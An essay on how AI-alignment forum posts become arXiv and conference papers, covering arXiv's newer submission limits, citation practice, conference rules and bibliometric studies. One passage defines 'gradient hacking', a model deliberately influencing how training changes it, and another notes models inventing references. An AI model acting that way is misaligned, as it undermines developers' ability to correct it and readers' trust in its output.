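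Most of these estimates are from 2022, and AI tools can now do much of the typesetting and some of the rewriting. A current model can probably do in minutes nearly all of the LaTeX work that Nanda paid $200 for. The additional experiments also take less of an author's time when AI agents can write the code. An author still has to anticipate reviewers' objections and check the answers. Easier conversion has also brought arXiv far more papers than its volunteers can easily handle, and it has responded with stricter rules.

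### arXiv's rules since 2025

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. By September 2026 the monthly number had reached 40,363, so the second doubling took two years instead of eight. These figures are from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, who adds that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Over the past year or so, arXiv has made four changes that matter to forum authors:

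| Date | Change | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers need acceptance after peer review | Authors in computer science |
| January 2026 | An academic email address no longer replaces an endorsement | First-time submitters |
| May 2026 | One-year suspension for submitting unchecked AI output | All authors |
| October 2026 | At most two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time | All submitters |

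arXiv announced the first change in *Attention Authors* (2025). According to The Decoder, it was formally not a new rule, because review articles and position papers had never been among arXiv's official content types. Moderators had let them in at their own discretion. The news site 404 Media describes a review article as an overview of current research on a topic, and a position paper as the academic equivalent of an opinion piece.

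Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, one of the conceptual texts on JanB's list, argues for a view of the risks from advanced AI, so a moderator could reasonably call it a position paper. Rice's paper might face the same objection today because it sets out the arguments for a research program. The Goodhart paper has a better case because it proposes its own classification.

For these texts, the rule reverses the usual order by putting peer review before arXiv, so a preprint is no longer an easy step between the forum and peer review. The rule would not affect the grokking paper or ordinary research on the social effects of technology.

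Authors who have an AI model convert their posts risk these suspensions. arXiv allows AI tools if authors disclose any significant use, but it holds every author responsible for the whole text. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover instructions from the model to fill in real numbers. A forum post with only a few links needs a proper bibliography when it becomes a paper, and a careless author might let a model invent references.

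The October 2026 limit applies in every category. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how many papers an author with AI tools should be allowed to submit. Thomas Dietterich, the moderator who had reportedly liked the grokking post, now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. Gault (2026) quotes him as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. For those papers, arXiv has lost some of its speed advantage over conferences.

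A limit of two papers a month is enough for most forum authors. At Rice's pace, converting two posts would take 178 hours, more than a month of full-time work. The limit matters more to people who convert posts quickly or have a large backlog. Someone with ten old posts would need five months to submit them all.

The limit of 24 papers a year per account would also hinder a plan that several people liked in 2022, for a paid editor to convert the best forum posts into papers and publish them on the authors' behalf. The authors could submit from their own accounts instead, but then each newcomer would need an endorsement.

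The limit applies to the submitter, not to every author of a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Someone who works alone can't do that. Avasthi also notes that rejected submissions count toward the limit of two a month, so under the current rules Nanda's two failed attempts would have used up a month's allowance if he had made them in the same month. Revised versions of a paper already on arXiv don't count as new submissions.

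A short post may also be too narrow to submit as its own paper. Gault reports that arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more salami papers, which divide one study into several articles. Alignment researchers often post small updates, as they did between the sparse autoencoder interim report and the September 2023 paper. Each update can be useful to forum readers, but a moderator who received them as separate papers might well ask the authors to combine them.

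Submissions did not fall immediately after the limit took effect. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. The total might have been higher without the limit, but one month is too short to tell.

### Which posts become papers

Forum posts that become papers are not a random sample, because the rules favor experiments and proofs over opinion, overviews and loosely structured conceptual work. This preference predates the 2025 rule, as Byrnes found, but a conceptual paper like Manheim and Garrabrant's was easier to get accepted in 2018 than it would be now.

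Turning a post into a paper also takes time or help with the writing. Rice and Manheim could spend well over 100 hours on a text that forum readers already had, and Nanda had a co-author who was good at writing papers and willing to do most of the writing. An equally good post by someone with a full-time job and no such co-author may never become a paper. AI tools should narrow this gap, though they also help everyone else competing for the moderators' attention.

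The evidence on affiliation is weaker. The grokking paper got through moderation after two Berkeley researchers joined, but Manheim had no trouble without an affiliation. These accounts come from a few people who chose to share them, so they can't show how often moderators treat independent researchers differently. Affiliation probably also helps indirectly, because universities and research organizations provide endorsers, co-authors and paid time to write.

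Authors choose which posts to submit before arXiv or a conference screens them. They are more likely to spend 100 hours on a post that readers admired, and Hendrycks wanted only the forums' "very best content" on arXiv. This selection would bias any comparison of citation counts between republished posts and other posts.

A useful post may never become a paper. The interim report on sparse autoencoders remained a forum post, but other researchers built papers on its method.

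## Which version researchers are expected to cite

An author who uses a result from a post that later became a paper has to decide which version to cite. The best choice depends on what the reference is for:

- Credit: naming whoever had the idea first.
- Evidence: pointing to the best support for a claim.
- Access: letting readers find the text and check it.

Suppose Okafor's 2023 post tested one reward model, a model that scores another model's answers, on 20 rare instructions and 20 common ones. It ignored 7 of the rare instructions and 3 of the common ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Okafor's 2024 conference paper repeats the test with 2,000 instructions of each kind on six models and finds about the same difference. Three simple rules give different results:

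| Rule | Credit | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite the earliest version | Correct date | Weak test | Good while the post stays online |
| Cite the reviewed version | Right person, a year late | Strong test | Good |
| Cite both | Correct date | Strong test | Good |

Citing only the paper does Okafor very little harm if nobody else was working on the problem. But if another team published the same finding in late 2023, a bibliography that dates Okafor's work to 2024 makes it look as if Okafor found it second. Citing only the post is worse for readers, who have to judge the claim from 40 instructions.

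A reasonable default is to cite the paper, and to add the post if the date matters or if the post contains something the paper leaves out. When citing both, it is best to explain what each contributed, for example that Okafor noticed the effect in 2023 and confirmed it on six models in 2024, because readers can't tell from names and years in brackets which text has the strong test.

Posts are easy to open, but their authors can rewrite them. The steering post, for example, gained a paragraph on related work after a reader's criticism. Someone who follows an old reference may read a different text from the one that was cited. arXiv keeps numbered versions of each preprint, so a reference can specify the one used.

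### The argument under the steering post

Dan Hendrycks, the reader who criticized the related work, thought the post gave too little attention to "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic", which Ludwig Schmidt and others had put on arXiv in December 2022, five months before the post. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a model on a task, then subtracts its old weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the new ones. Adding the difference to a model's weights strengthens an ability, and subtracting it weakens one. Activation addition changes only the model's activations, not its weights.

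Part of the disagreement came from a formatting break, which made Hendrycks think the related work section cited only two papers. It cited 14, some of them in footnotes. But the post's only comparison with task arithmetic was one sentence in a footnote.

One commenter then objected that Schmidt's task arithmetic team hadn't been first to combine weights either. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting abilities this way since October. Hendrycks replied that the usual standard is when "a standard-sized paper first appeared on arXiv", which made the team first. He was defending the paper against the Stable Diffusion users' informal work, and the steering post came after the paper by any standard.

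Taken together, his comments make roughly this argument:

1. Task arithmetic and activation addition are similar ideas.
2. Priority depends on when a full-length paper first appeared on arXiv.
3. Any other standard would encourage people to rush out fragments before doing careful research.
4. Schmidt's team therefore deserves credit for the idea, and the steering authors should have compared the two methods thoroughly.

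Most objections were to the first premise. One of the steering authors called the two methods very different because task arithmetic requires fine-tuning. Another commenter added that activation addition needs no training and only a tiny amount of data. Hendrycks asked whether activation addition performed worse, and the commenter agreed that a direct comparison would be sensible, perhaps on reducing toxicity.

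Another commenter sided with Hendrycks. They saw changes to weights and changes to activations as variations on one idea, and worried that describing the post's method as new would mislead readers who didn't know the earlier research.

Task arithmetic and activation addition are the same idea only if it is described broadly, as adding a difference between two vectors. The post itself cites research on word meanings from 2013 that did this, so Schmidt's team wasn't first. Task arithmetic doesn't add the difference between two prompts' activations, so the narrower description doesn't support crediting Schmidt's team with activation addition either. Hendrycks had a better case for a fuller comparison, because readers needed one to judge how new the method was. The later paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), lists unifying "past literature on related topics" among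 its contributions.

Li and colleagues published Inference-Time Intervention between the steering post and its preprint. Under the second premise's arXiv standard, they were first with whatever the two methods share, even though their paper cites the steering post. The convention Hendrycks described may well be the usual one, but here it gives the wrong order of publication.

Hendrycks was probably right that rewarding the earliest fragment would produce more fragments. But dating ideas by arXiv doesn't prevent a race, since arXiv now has its own problem with thin papers. His requirement of a standard-sized paper discourages fragments more than the choice of website does. The drawback is that authors who post early could lose priority to anyone who writes a paper faster. Some would keep their results private until the paper was ready and miss out on readers' comments. In the same discussion,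 one of the steering authors thanked a critic for a comment that would probably improve the upcoming paper.

Another commenter compared posting on LessWrong to submitting a paper to a journal, with the comments serving as peer review. Journals often print the date they received a paper, so by this comparison a post could establish priority even if the work was unfinished. That seems fairer than the arXiv standard, provided the post states the idea clearly enough for others to use it.

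### What the conferences require

The written rules of NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL don't mention forum posts, but they mostly settle how authors should treat the posts. All three distinguish citing a text from comparing one's results with it, which can require new experiments. They also excuse authors from some comparisons with *concurrent* work, which appeared at about the same time as their own.

| Conference | What counts as concurrent | Citing unreviewed work | If authors leave it out |
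|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Papers online after 1 March 2026 | Required if it influenced the submission | Could count against the paper |
| ICLR 2026 | Papers from peer-reviewed venues in the last two months | Strongly encouraged if the authors know of it | Reviewers can't reject the paper for lacking a comparison |
| ACL | Papers from the last three months before the deadline | Expected if the authors know of it and it seems sound | Reviewers should usually give the benefit of the doubt |

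NeurIPS treats arXiv papers like published ones. It won't reject a submission because of a comparison with concurrent work, but it still expects authors to cite and discuss that work. If a paper influenced the submission, it counts as prior work whatever its date. The rule doesn't define "paper", and the area chair decides difficult cases, including how to date a text. A long research post with experiments, like the steering post, probably qualifies. A short post or a comment might not, though an author who took an idea from one should still cite it.

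Under ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, authors don't have to compare their results with papers that exist only on arXiv, however old those papers are, because arXiv has no peer review. The exemption should also cover forum posts, which aren't peer reviewed either. Hendrycks's remark that conferences count only published papers as prior art is close to ICLR's rule but doesn't match NeurIPS's current rule.

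ACL's policy is the clearest about unusual formats. Authors should cite relevant earlier work "regardless of when and how that work was presented" and must credit anything that influenced them, which plainly includes forum posts. ACL also tells authors that once a refereed publication has replaced a preprint, they should cite the publication "in addition to or instead of" the preprint. An older section of the policy, on anonymity, defines a preprint as any unrefereed paper posted online. If that definition also applies to citations, Okafor's post counts as a preprint, and an author who cites the conference paper may cite the post too but doesn't have to.

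Reviewers can do little to enforce this for posts. ACL asks them to point out relevant work that a paper missed, but generally not to penalize authors for missing a preprint, especially a recent or little-cited one. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes the reviewing, treats a missing reference as a problem only if the work was highly relevant and published at least three months before the deadline. It adds that publishing is "not the same as 'put on arXiv'". Reviewers are expected to list other missing references as suggestions.

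Submissions are anonymous, so authors who republish their own posts can reveal their identity by citing the earlier version. NeurIPS lets them leave the submission's own preprint uncited, and ICLR forbids explicit references to a nearly identical arXiv version. But in its 2027 author guidelines, ICLR tells authors who write a follow-up paper to cite their earlier arXiv paper in the third person, as if somebody else had written it.

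If ICLR treats posts like arXiv papers, Okafor should cite a post that the submission extends but leave out one that it merely republishes. Okafor can add the omitted reference to the final version after acceptance. Otherwise, readers may never learn that the post exists.

### Usernames and changing author lists

Even an author who wants to credit a post may not know whom to name. A podcast page credits the steering post to "TurnTrout et al.", using the forum username of its first author, Alex Turner. A reader who doesn't know the username could take "TurnTrout et al." and "Turner et al." for two different teams. If the author's real name is public, the bibliography can give it with the username in brackets. Otherwise, as with JanB, the username is the only name available. The steering post reduced the problem by ending with a suggested citation.

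Replacing the post with the paper can also change who appears to deserve the credit:

- Garrabrant posted the Goodhart taxonomy alone, but the paper's reference begins with Manheim.
- A short citation of the grokking paper, "Nanda et al.", leaves out Lieberum's name.
- Citing only the steering preprint gives Gavin Leech, who joined for the paper, a share of the credit for the original idea, while citing only the post leaves out his contribution to the later version.

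Citing both versions largely solves this. It doesn't help commenters, such as the reader who found a way to steer the model toward French, unless the paper lists them as coauthors. NeurIPS and ICLR don't allow new coauthors after the abstract deadline. After that, the final version can still acknowledge a commenter, but citation databases don't count acknowledgments.

### A tool for finding the published version

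Authors who prefer to cite the reviewed version must first find out whether one exists. *PreprintResolver* (Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich, 2023) describes a tool that looks for published versions of arXiv preprints. The paper reports that about 78% of arXiv's computer science preprints had neither a DOI nor a journal reference for a published version.

The user enters an arXiv number, and the tool works in four steps:

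1. It gets the preprint's title, authors and any DOI from arXiv.
2. It searches four databases: DBLP, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
3. It discards results that are just the preprint itself, have no venue or publication type, or have a conflicting DOI.
4. Unless a database already links the result to the arXiv number, it compares titles and authors. The titles must differ by less than 5% of their characters, and more than 70% of the authors must match.

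It then returns a bibliography entry for each match. The title rule lets a 50-character title differ by only two characters. The author rule is looser. The preprint and ICLR version of the sparse autoencoder paper pass it because four of five surnames match, despite the change from Riggs to Smith.

Bloch and colleagues tested the tool on 1,000 randomly chosen computer science preprints from before 2022 that had no publication information on arXiv. It found a published version for 603 of them, or 60.3%:

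| Database | Preprints with a match |
|---|---|
| DBLP | 511 |
| Semantic Scholar | 487 |
| Crossref | 468 |
| OpenAlex | 299 |
| Any of the four | 603 |

The tool found matches for 603 of the 1,000 preprints. Searching several databases helped, since the best one alone missed 92 of the 603. Some of the other 397 preprints may never have been published, so the tool's success rate among published papers is probably higher than 60%. The team checked 100 of the 603 by hand and found at least one plausible match for each. Nine had two matches, and in three of those, one match was wrong or impossible to trace. The team recommends the tool for individual searches that a person checks, and less for long lists.

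The tool can't do the same for a forum post. A post has no arXiv number to enter, and the four databases have few records of posts. Its filter also removes preprints from the results, although a preprint is exactly what someone with an old reference to the steering post would need. Relaxing those restrictions wouldn't be enough, because forum authors often change the title and add co-authors:

| Post and later paper | Authors in common | Passes the author rule | Passes the title rule |
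|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart taxonomy | 1 of 2 | No | No |
| Grokking | 2 of 5 | No | No |
| Activation addition | 5 of 6 | Yes | No |

If authors routinely used such tools, references to preprints would become references to conference papers, but references to posts would not change. In the invented example of 100 citing papers, the conference version's count could rise from 38 to 88, but it would still exclude the 12 papers that cite only the post.

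A similar tool for posts would need a list that pairs each post with its paper. Some of these pairings are already recorded on the forums. The steering post, for example, now begins with a note that links to the preprint. Software could collect such notes if authors wrote them in a standard form.

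## Whether republication is what makes forum work count

A tool that finds published versions can't help a post that doesn't have one. Many forum authors suspect that such a post doesn't count in machine learning, which can mean three different things:

| Sense of "count" | What it means | Claim about republication |
|---|---|---|
| Referenced | Machine learning papers cite the work | Researchers cite forum work only once it is a paper |
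| Recorded | A database has a record of the work and counts its citations | Databases count citations only for republished work |
| Included | The work is in the data of a bibliometric study | Studies of the field cover only republished work |

A forum post can be considered worth citing and still be left out of a study's data. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* lists an Alignment Forum post in its bibliography, but its method could not have counted that post, and its data contain no forum posts.

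One good counterexample would refute any of these claims. It is harder to tell whether republication makes work count *more*, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

### The logit lens

In 2020, a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in the post *interpreting GPT*. The technique shows what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation.

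The largest version of GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers and changes this list in 48 successive layers. After the last layer, it converts the list into a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more likely the model thinks that token is to come next. nostalgebraist applied this final conversion to the lists in the earlier layers:

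LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W

Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and W is the table of weights the model uses for its final conversion.

In early layers the results were often nonsense. A reasonable guess usually appeared somewhere in the middle, and the later layers refined it. In one surprising case, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly only in the very last layers. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what happens inside the model.

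Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the technique worked much less well on several newer models. On two of them, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had been given. One reason is that a model may represent the same information differently in different layers, so the final conversion misreads the earlier ones. The *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

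TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and list of numbers b. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens and was less biased toward particular tokens.

The tuned lens paper is later work by eight other authors, so its citations should not be added to those of nostalgebraist's post. nostalgebraist seems never to have turned the post into a paper. The post does mention a follow-up, a code notebook from May 2021 that tried the lens on more models. Belrose and colleagues cite nostalgebraist twice, once for the 2020 post and once for a 2021 result that presumably comes from the notebook. A work's citations can therefore be split even if it was never turned into a paper.

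Belrose and colleagues also list four earlier uses of the logit lens. Three are papers, by teams led by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and Danny Halawi. The fourth, by Beren Millidge and Sid Black, is a forum post. Dar's and Geva's papers are from 2022, so academic researchers were using the technique before the tuned lens paper appeared. On the forums, more than 60 posts and comments link to *interpreting GPT*, some from July 2026, but databases don't count these links as citations.

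The first claim is therefore false, since researchers outside the forums used the logit lens and cited the post without waiting for a paper. But the logit lens had unusual advantages. It had a memorable name, and anyone could try it in the notebook that came with the post. People who use a named technique need to cite something for it, and here they had only the post. A long argument about the risks of AI would be harder to use and easier to leave out of a bibliography.

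A new term can have the same effect as a new technique. *Gradient hacking* is the idea that a model might deliberately influence how training changes it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), an arXiv preprint, cites a 2019 LessWrong post as the term's "canonical coinage". Its bibliography also includes a brief forum note from April 2026, but for Goodhart's law it lists the arXiv paper by Manheim and Garrabrant.

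These entries would fit a habit of citing the paper if there is one and the post if there isn't. If most authors did this, republication would move references from the post to the paper without adding many new ones. One bibliography isn't enough to establish how common the habit is, especially since its authors work on alignment and already know the forums.

### Records without republication

The second claim is also false, although it fairly describes what most people see when they look up a researcher. Google Scholar can create a citation-only record for a post that other texts cite. In the discussion of *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a commenter who had cited such posts in academic articles thought Google had found them through those citations.

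Even Scopus data can be used to study citations to blog posts that haven't been republished as papers. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2017) used them to study which publications cited its blogs, and found that more than 80% of the citing articles and books were in the social sciences.

But finding citations to forum posts takes a special search, and a hiring committee that checks a candidate's Scopus profile is unlikely to run one. It will see citations to the candidate's conference papers. Putting the posts on arXiv wouldn't help much, because Scopus keeps preprints apart from published papers, so the candidate would need conference versions.

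### What bibliometric studies include

The third claim is about the rules that researchers set for their own data, so it can be checked by reading those rules.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for papers with a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with building, running or retiring a system. This gave 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following the references and citations of 11 influential papers, a method called *snowballing*. After reading the papers, they kept 383. They acknowledge that they left out work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that snowballing brought in only some of the important arXiv papers.

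For Mind the Gap, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using records from DBLP and the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. They excluded arXiv preprints, partly because preprints haven't been peer reviewed and partly because many are earlier versions of conference papers and could be counted twice. These reasons make sense for a study of conferences, but the exclusion also means that the study misses results published only on arXiv, just as it misses those published only on LessWrong.

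In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) chose papers by where their authors worked. They studied five AI companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as research on safety and reliability. Most of the records came from OpenAlex, which covers most of arXiv. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

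This collection includes research posts from the two companies' blogs, except those that only duplicate a paper. An OpenAI researcher's blog post can therefore be included without peer review or republication, while the same text posted on LessWrong by an independent researcher would be excluded. The rule on duplicates is sensible and would work just as well for forum posts.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relaxed their earlier rule in a second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analyzed 3,555 papers, about half of them on AI safety. Because the newest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, they added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. They still warn that the data may miss discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

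*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) did include the forums. It collected 2,138 texts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers on alignment, along with books, newsletters, lecture transcripts and other material. It also used 28,259 LessWrong texts as a baseline. The study is also an example of a changed title, since it appears on arXiv as *Researching Alignment Research* (2022).

| Study | Sample | Forum post | arXiv preprint | Conference version |
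|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 papers | No | Only through snowballing | If the search finds it |
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* | 6,442 papers | No | No | If it is from one of 12 conferences |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 papers | No | If an author is at one of 11 institutions | If an author is at one of 11 institutions |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 3,555 papers | No | If it is from one of 35 labs or researchers | If it meets their criteria |
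| *Understanding AI alignment research* | 2,138 forum texts and 707 arXiv papers, plus other material | Yes | Yes | Mostly through arXiv |

Four of the five studies include forum work only if it was republished, and republication often isn't enough. For example, the grokking paper's title, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, has none of the three safety words that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for in 2023, so they could have found it only if one of those words was in the abstract or keywords.

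Strauss and colleagues divide credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. If the grokking paper passed their filters, Berkeley would get two-fifths of a paper for two of the five authors, and the three independent researchers would add nothing to any institution's total. Mind the Gap measures who writes papers together, and its author network excludes anyone with only one paper in the data. That removes about 78% of the authors, so a forum author who republished one post at ICLR could still be missing.

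These rules are a poor guide to influence, as the people who set them often admit. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, but noted that considerable interesting research appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

In the alignment study, forum texts outnumber arXiv papers by three to one. Many are short, so they don't represent three times as much research, but leaving them out removes a large part of the field's writing. More studies could include them in future. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, presents a new database of papers, and its author is working on a way to add the forums. If that succeeds, some old posts will count in the third sense without anyone republishing them.

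### Why a simple comparison misleads

Forum work might still get more citations if its authors republish it. Comparing the citations of republished posts with those of other posts would not be enough to show this, because a large difference could appear even if republication had no effect.

Suppose 20 out of 100 posts are strong and will each get 50 citations whatever happens. The other 80 will get 5 each. Authors mostly republish their best work, so they turn 15 of the strong posts and 5 of the weaker ones into papers:

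| Group | Strong posts | Weaker posts | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republished | 15 | 5 | 38.8 |
| Not republished | 5 | 75 | 7.8 |

The republished posts have five times as many citations on average, although republication did nothing.

Comparing the same work before and after republication avoids this problem but has others. For example, the paper usually contains new evidence, as the grokking paper did. If citations rose afterwards, the new experiments may be the reason, and the authors could have added those to the post.

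The field also keeps growing, so a work can gain citations without becoming more popular relative to other work. If a post had 2 citations in 2022 and four times as many papers on the subject came out in 2024, the work would have 8 citations in 2024 just by keeping its share. A paper version with 10 citations that year would have only 2 more than that.

The timing of republication isn't random either. Readers of the steering post asked for an arXiv version within days, when interest in the technique was already rising. If authors tend to write papers at such moments, citations will go up after republication partly because they were going up anyway. Older work has also had longer to gather citations, so totals from different years aren't comparable.

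Nobody has solved all of these problems for forum posts. Two studies of arXiv papers deal with some of them.

### Posting on arXiv before acceptance

Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, studied 4,392 papers published at 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016. All of the papers were on arXiv, some posted before the conference accepted them and others afterwards. The team didn't have every acceptance date, so it classed a paper as early if it was on arXiv no later than 28 days after the submission deadline.

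They then counted each paper's citations in the calendar year after the conference and fitted a model of the form

expected citations = exp(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the paper, such as whether it was posted early, and each w is a weight estimated from the data. The model also included the conference, the highest h-index among the authors, and how long the paper had been on arXiv. The weight for early posting was 0.503. Since exp(0.503) is 1.65, early papers had 65% more citations than otherwise similar late ones. The 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 94%.

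The difference was larger, at 75%, for what the team called influential citations. These exclude self-citations and include, for example, citations from papers that mention the cited work at least three times. The extra citations associated with early posting were therefore not all passing mentions.

Feldman and colleagues say clearly that they haven't shown early posting to be the cause. Their model doesn't include the paper's quality or where the authors worked. A team that knows its result is exciting may hurry to post it first, and such a result would probably attract citations anyway. Early papers have also nearly always been on arXiv for longer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of posting early from the effect of time on arXiv.

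Even if the whole 65% were causal, it wouldn't estimate what forum authors gain from republication. Every paper in the study ended up both on arXiv and at a conference, and the only difference was when arXiv readers first saw it. A forum author has already released the result early, so the study might be better evidence for posting on a forum while writing the paper than for converting a finished post, if the right people read the forum.

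### Before and after journal publication

Traag (2021), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, deals better with selection. Articles in famous journals get more citations, possibly because the journals choose articles that would have been cited often anywhere. Traag matched 727,186 arXiv preprints to their published versions and used references in Scopus to compare citations before and after publication.

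The method relies on a simple observation. Before a preprint appears in a journal, the journal's name can't affect how often people cite it. Early citations therefore give some idea of how attractive the work is by itself, whether because of its topic, its quality or its authors' reputation. Traag calls this the latent citation rate, φ. After publication, the rate becomes

φ × θ

where θ is a multiplier for the journal. If θ is 1, the journal makes no difference. The model also allows for the tendency of well-cited papers to attract more citations, and for interest to fade as papers age.

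For condensed matter physics in 2016, the multiplier was between 6.0 and 9.9 for *Nature* and between 7.5 and 12.0 for *Science*. Traag gives the example of a *Nature* article with about 200 citations. According to the model, it would have had fewer than 10 if it had stayed on arXiv. The gap is wider than the multiplier because expected long-term citations are roughly

m(exp(φθ) − 1)

where m is a constant. This grows faster than φθ itself, as early citations lead to later ones. Traag stresses that such individual predictions are very uncertain.

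Selection also mattered, because high-impact journals tended to publish preprints with higher latent rates. These journals also tended to have higher multipliers, so simply comparing citations across journals would mix the two effects.

This is much closer to the design needed to study forum work, because it follows the same research from one version to the next. But Traag considered it unlikely that peer review had improved the articles enough to explain the increase, because Klein and colleagues had found that preprints and published articles are nearly identical. That argument doesn't work for forum posts, since the steering and grokking papers differ from their posts in ways that could easily have attracted more readers.

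Traag also studied a different setting, mostly physics and mathematics, where journals matter more than conferences, and the starting point was arXiv rather than a forum. The data include only references from published articles. Traag expected that adding references from preprints would increase the citations before publication and so might lower the estimated effect of journals. The same correction could be important in machine learning, where much of the citing literature is on arXiv.

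The place of publication can probably affect citations to forum work too, even if the text hardly changes. Traag couldn't tell whether journals had brought the articles more readers or people simply preferred to cite a famous journal. The same question applies to republished forum work, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

### The "Publish or perish" debate

In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger argued that safety researchers should publish papers to reach more people. Some were content to talk to their colleagues, but he replied that people they didn't know might have valuable expertise. He said machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in alignment, and a paper would reach many who didn't read the forums. He thought researchers who couldn't write papers should learn how or hire someone to help.

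Krueger also suggested that funders might pay only for work that outsiders can understand and judge. He added, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on their subject has to talk to them first. A commenter pointed out that a newcomer only has to follow a link to the Alignment Forum, but this is true only for people who know the forum exists and can follow its vocabulary.

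A commenter who works on neuroscience and AI objected that, for some projects, getting a result into a conference could cut the amount of research and discussion by half or more. The commenter also thought researchers already had too much incentive to produce signs of progress that funders and employers can recognize, and too little to make actual progress.

Another participant replied that most of the benefits of publishing go to other people. Authors who consider only their own interests will therefore publish too little. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to authors' convenience, but it doesn't address the neuroscience commenter's objection that the *field* would lose more research than it gained in readers.

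Opinions on arXiv differed less. The neuroscience commenter thought it was sometimes a great choice, because a preprint takes much less time than peer review. Someone who wrote for both the forums and peer-reviewed publications said it offered "a lot of the benefit" without the drawbacks of review, though with less feedback. They are probably right for two of the three senses of counting, references and records in the free databases, but an arXiv paper won't get an author into a study like Mind the Gap.

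Some commenters doubted that academic publishing was worth imitating. One had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong and found public comments faster and more useful than private reviews. The commenter on neuroscience and AI believed that blog posts and emails had made more neuroscientists aware of their ideas than papers would have for the same effort. Both were judging from their own experience, and someone who readily writes to strangers may do well with any form of publication.

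Another commenter was sure that people who publish only on LessWrong get fewer citations. This is plausible, but the comment gave no figures.

A later reviewer of Krueger's post saw "significant movement" toward academic publishing over the following two years. If so, norms on the forums were changing while the field was growing quickly. A study comparing old posts with new papers would measure both changes along with any effect of republication.

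### A study that could decide the matter

The best approach without an experiment would be to follow the same results before and after republication, next to similar results that stayed on the forums. It could work as follows:

1. Choose posts that later became papers, using the four tests for whether two texts are the same work.
2. Match each one with a post that had no paper yet, but had a similar subject, date, score from readers and amount of evidence.
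3. Choose a fixed group of citing papers, such as all papers on interpretability at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.
4. Read their bibliographies every six months and count each paper once if it cites any version of the work.
5. Compare the change for the republished posts with the change for the others.

Suppose the results were these:

| Group | Citing papers per 1,000, before | Citing papers per 1,000, after | Change |
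|---|---|---|---|
| Republished | 4 | 20 | 5 times as many |
| Not republished | 3 | 9 | 3 times as many |

Counting per 1,000 papers removes the effect of a growing field. The unrepublished posts show how much interest would have risen without republication, so the estimated effect of republication is 5 ÷ 3, or an increase of about 67%. If the two groups' citation rates were already diverging before any paper appeared, the groups were poorly matched and the estimate would be unreliable.

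The researchers should also record what each citing paper uses. If most of these papers rely on something the post already contained, the new experiments are less likely to explain the increase in citations, although they may still have made the result more convincing. Searching for mentions of a technique, even in papers that don't cite its source, would help separate new users from people who already used the work but began citing it only once there was a paper.

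An experiment would be more convincing. Feldman and colleagues proposed that conferences randomly choose which willing authors post early on arXiv. A funder could do something similar for forum work by offering to pay for turning posts into papers and choosing among applicants by lottery. Authors who lost could still write a paper on their own, so the analysis would have to compare all the winners with all the losers, whether or not they produced a paper.

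The funder could separate the effect of the format from that of the added evidence by paying for the same new experiments in both groups. Authors in one group would publish the results in a paper, and those in the other would add them to the post. Any difference in citations would then come from the paper's form, its place of publication or the readers it reached.

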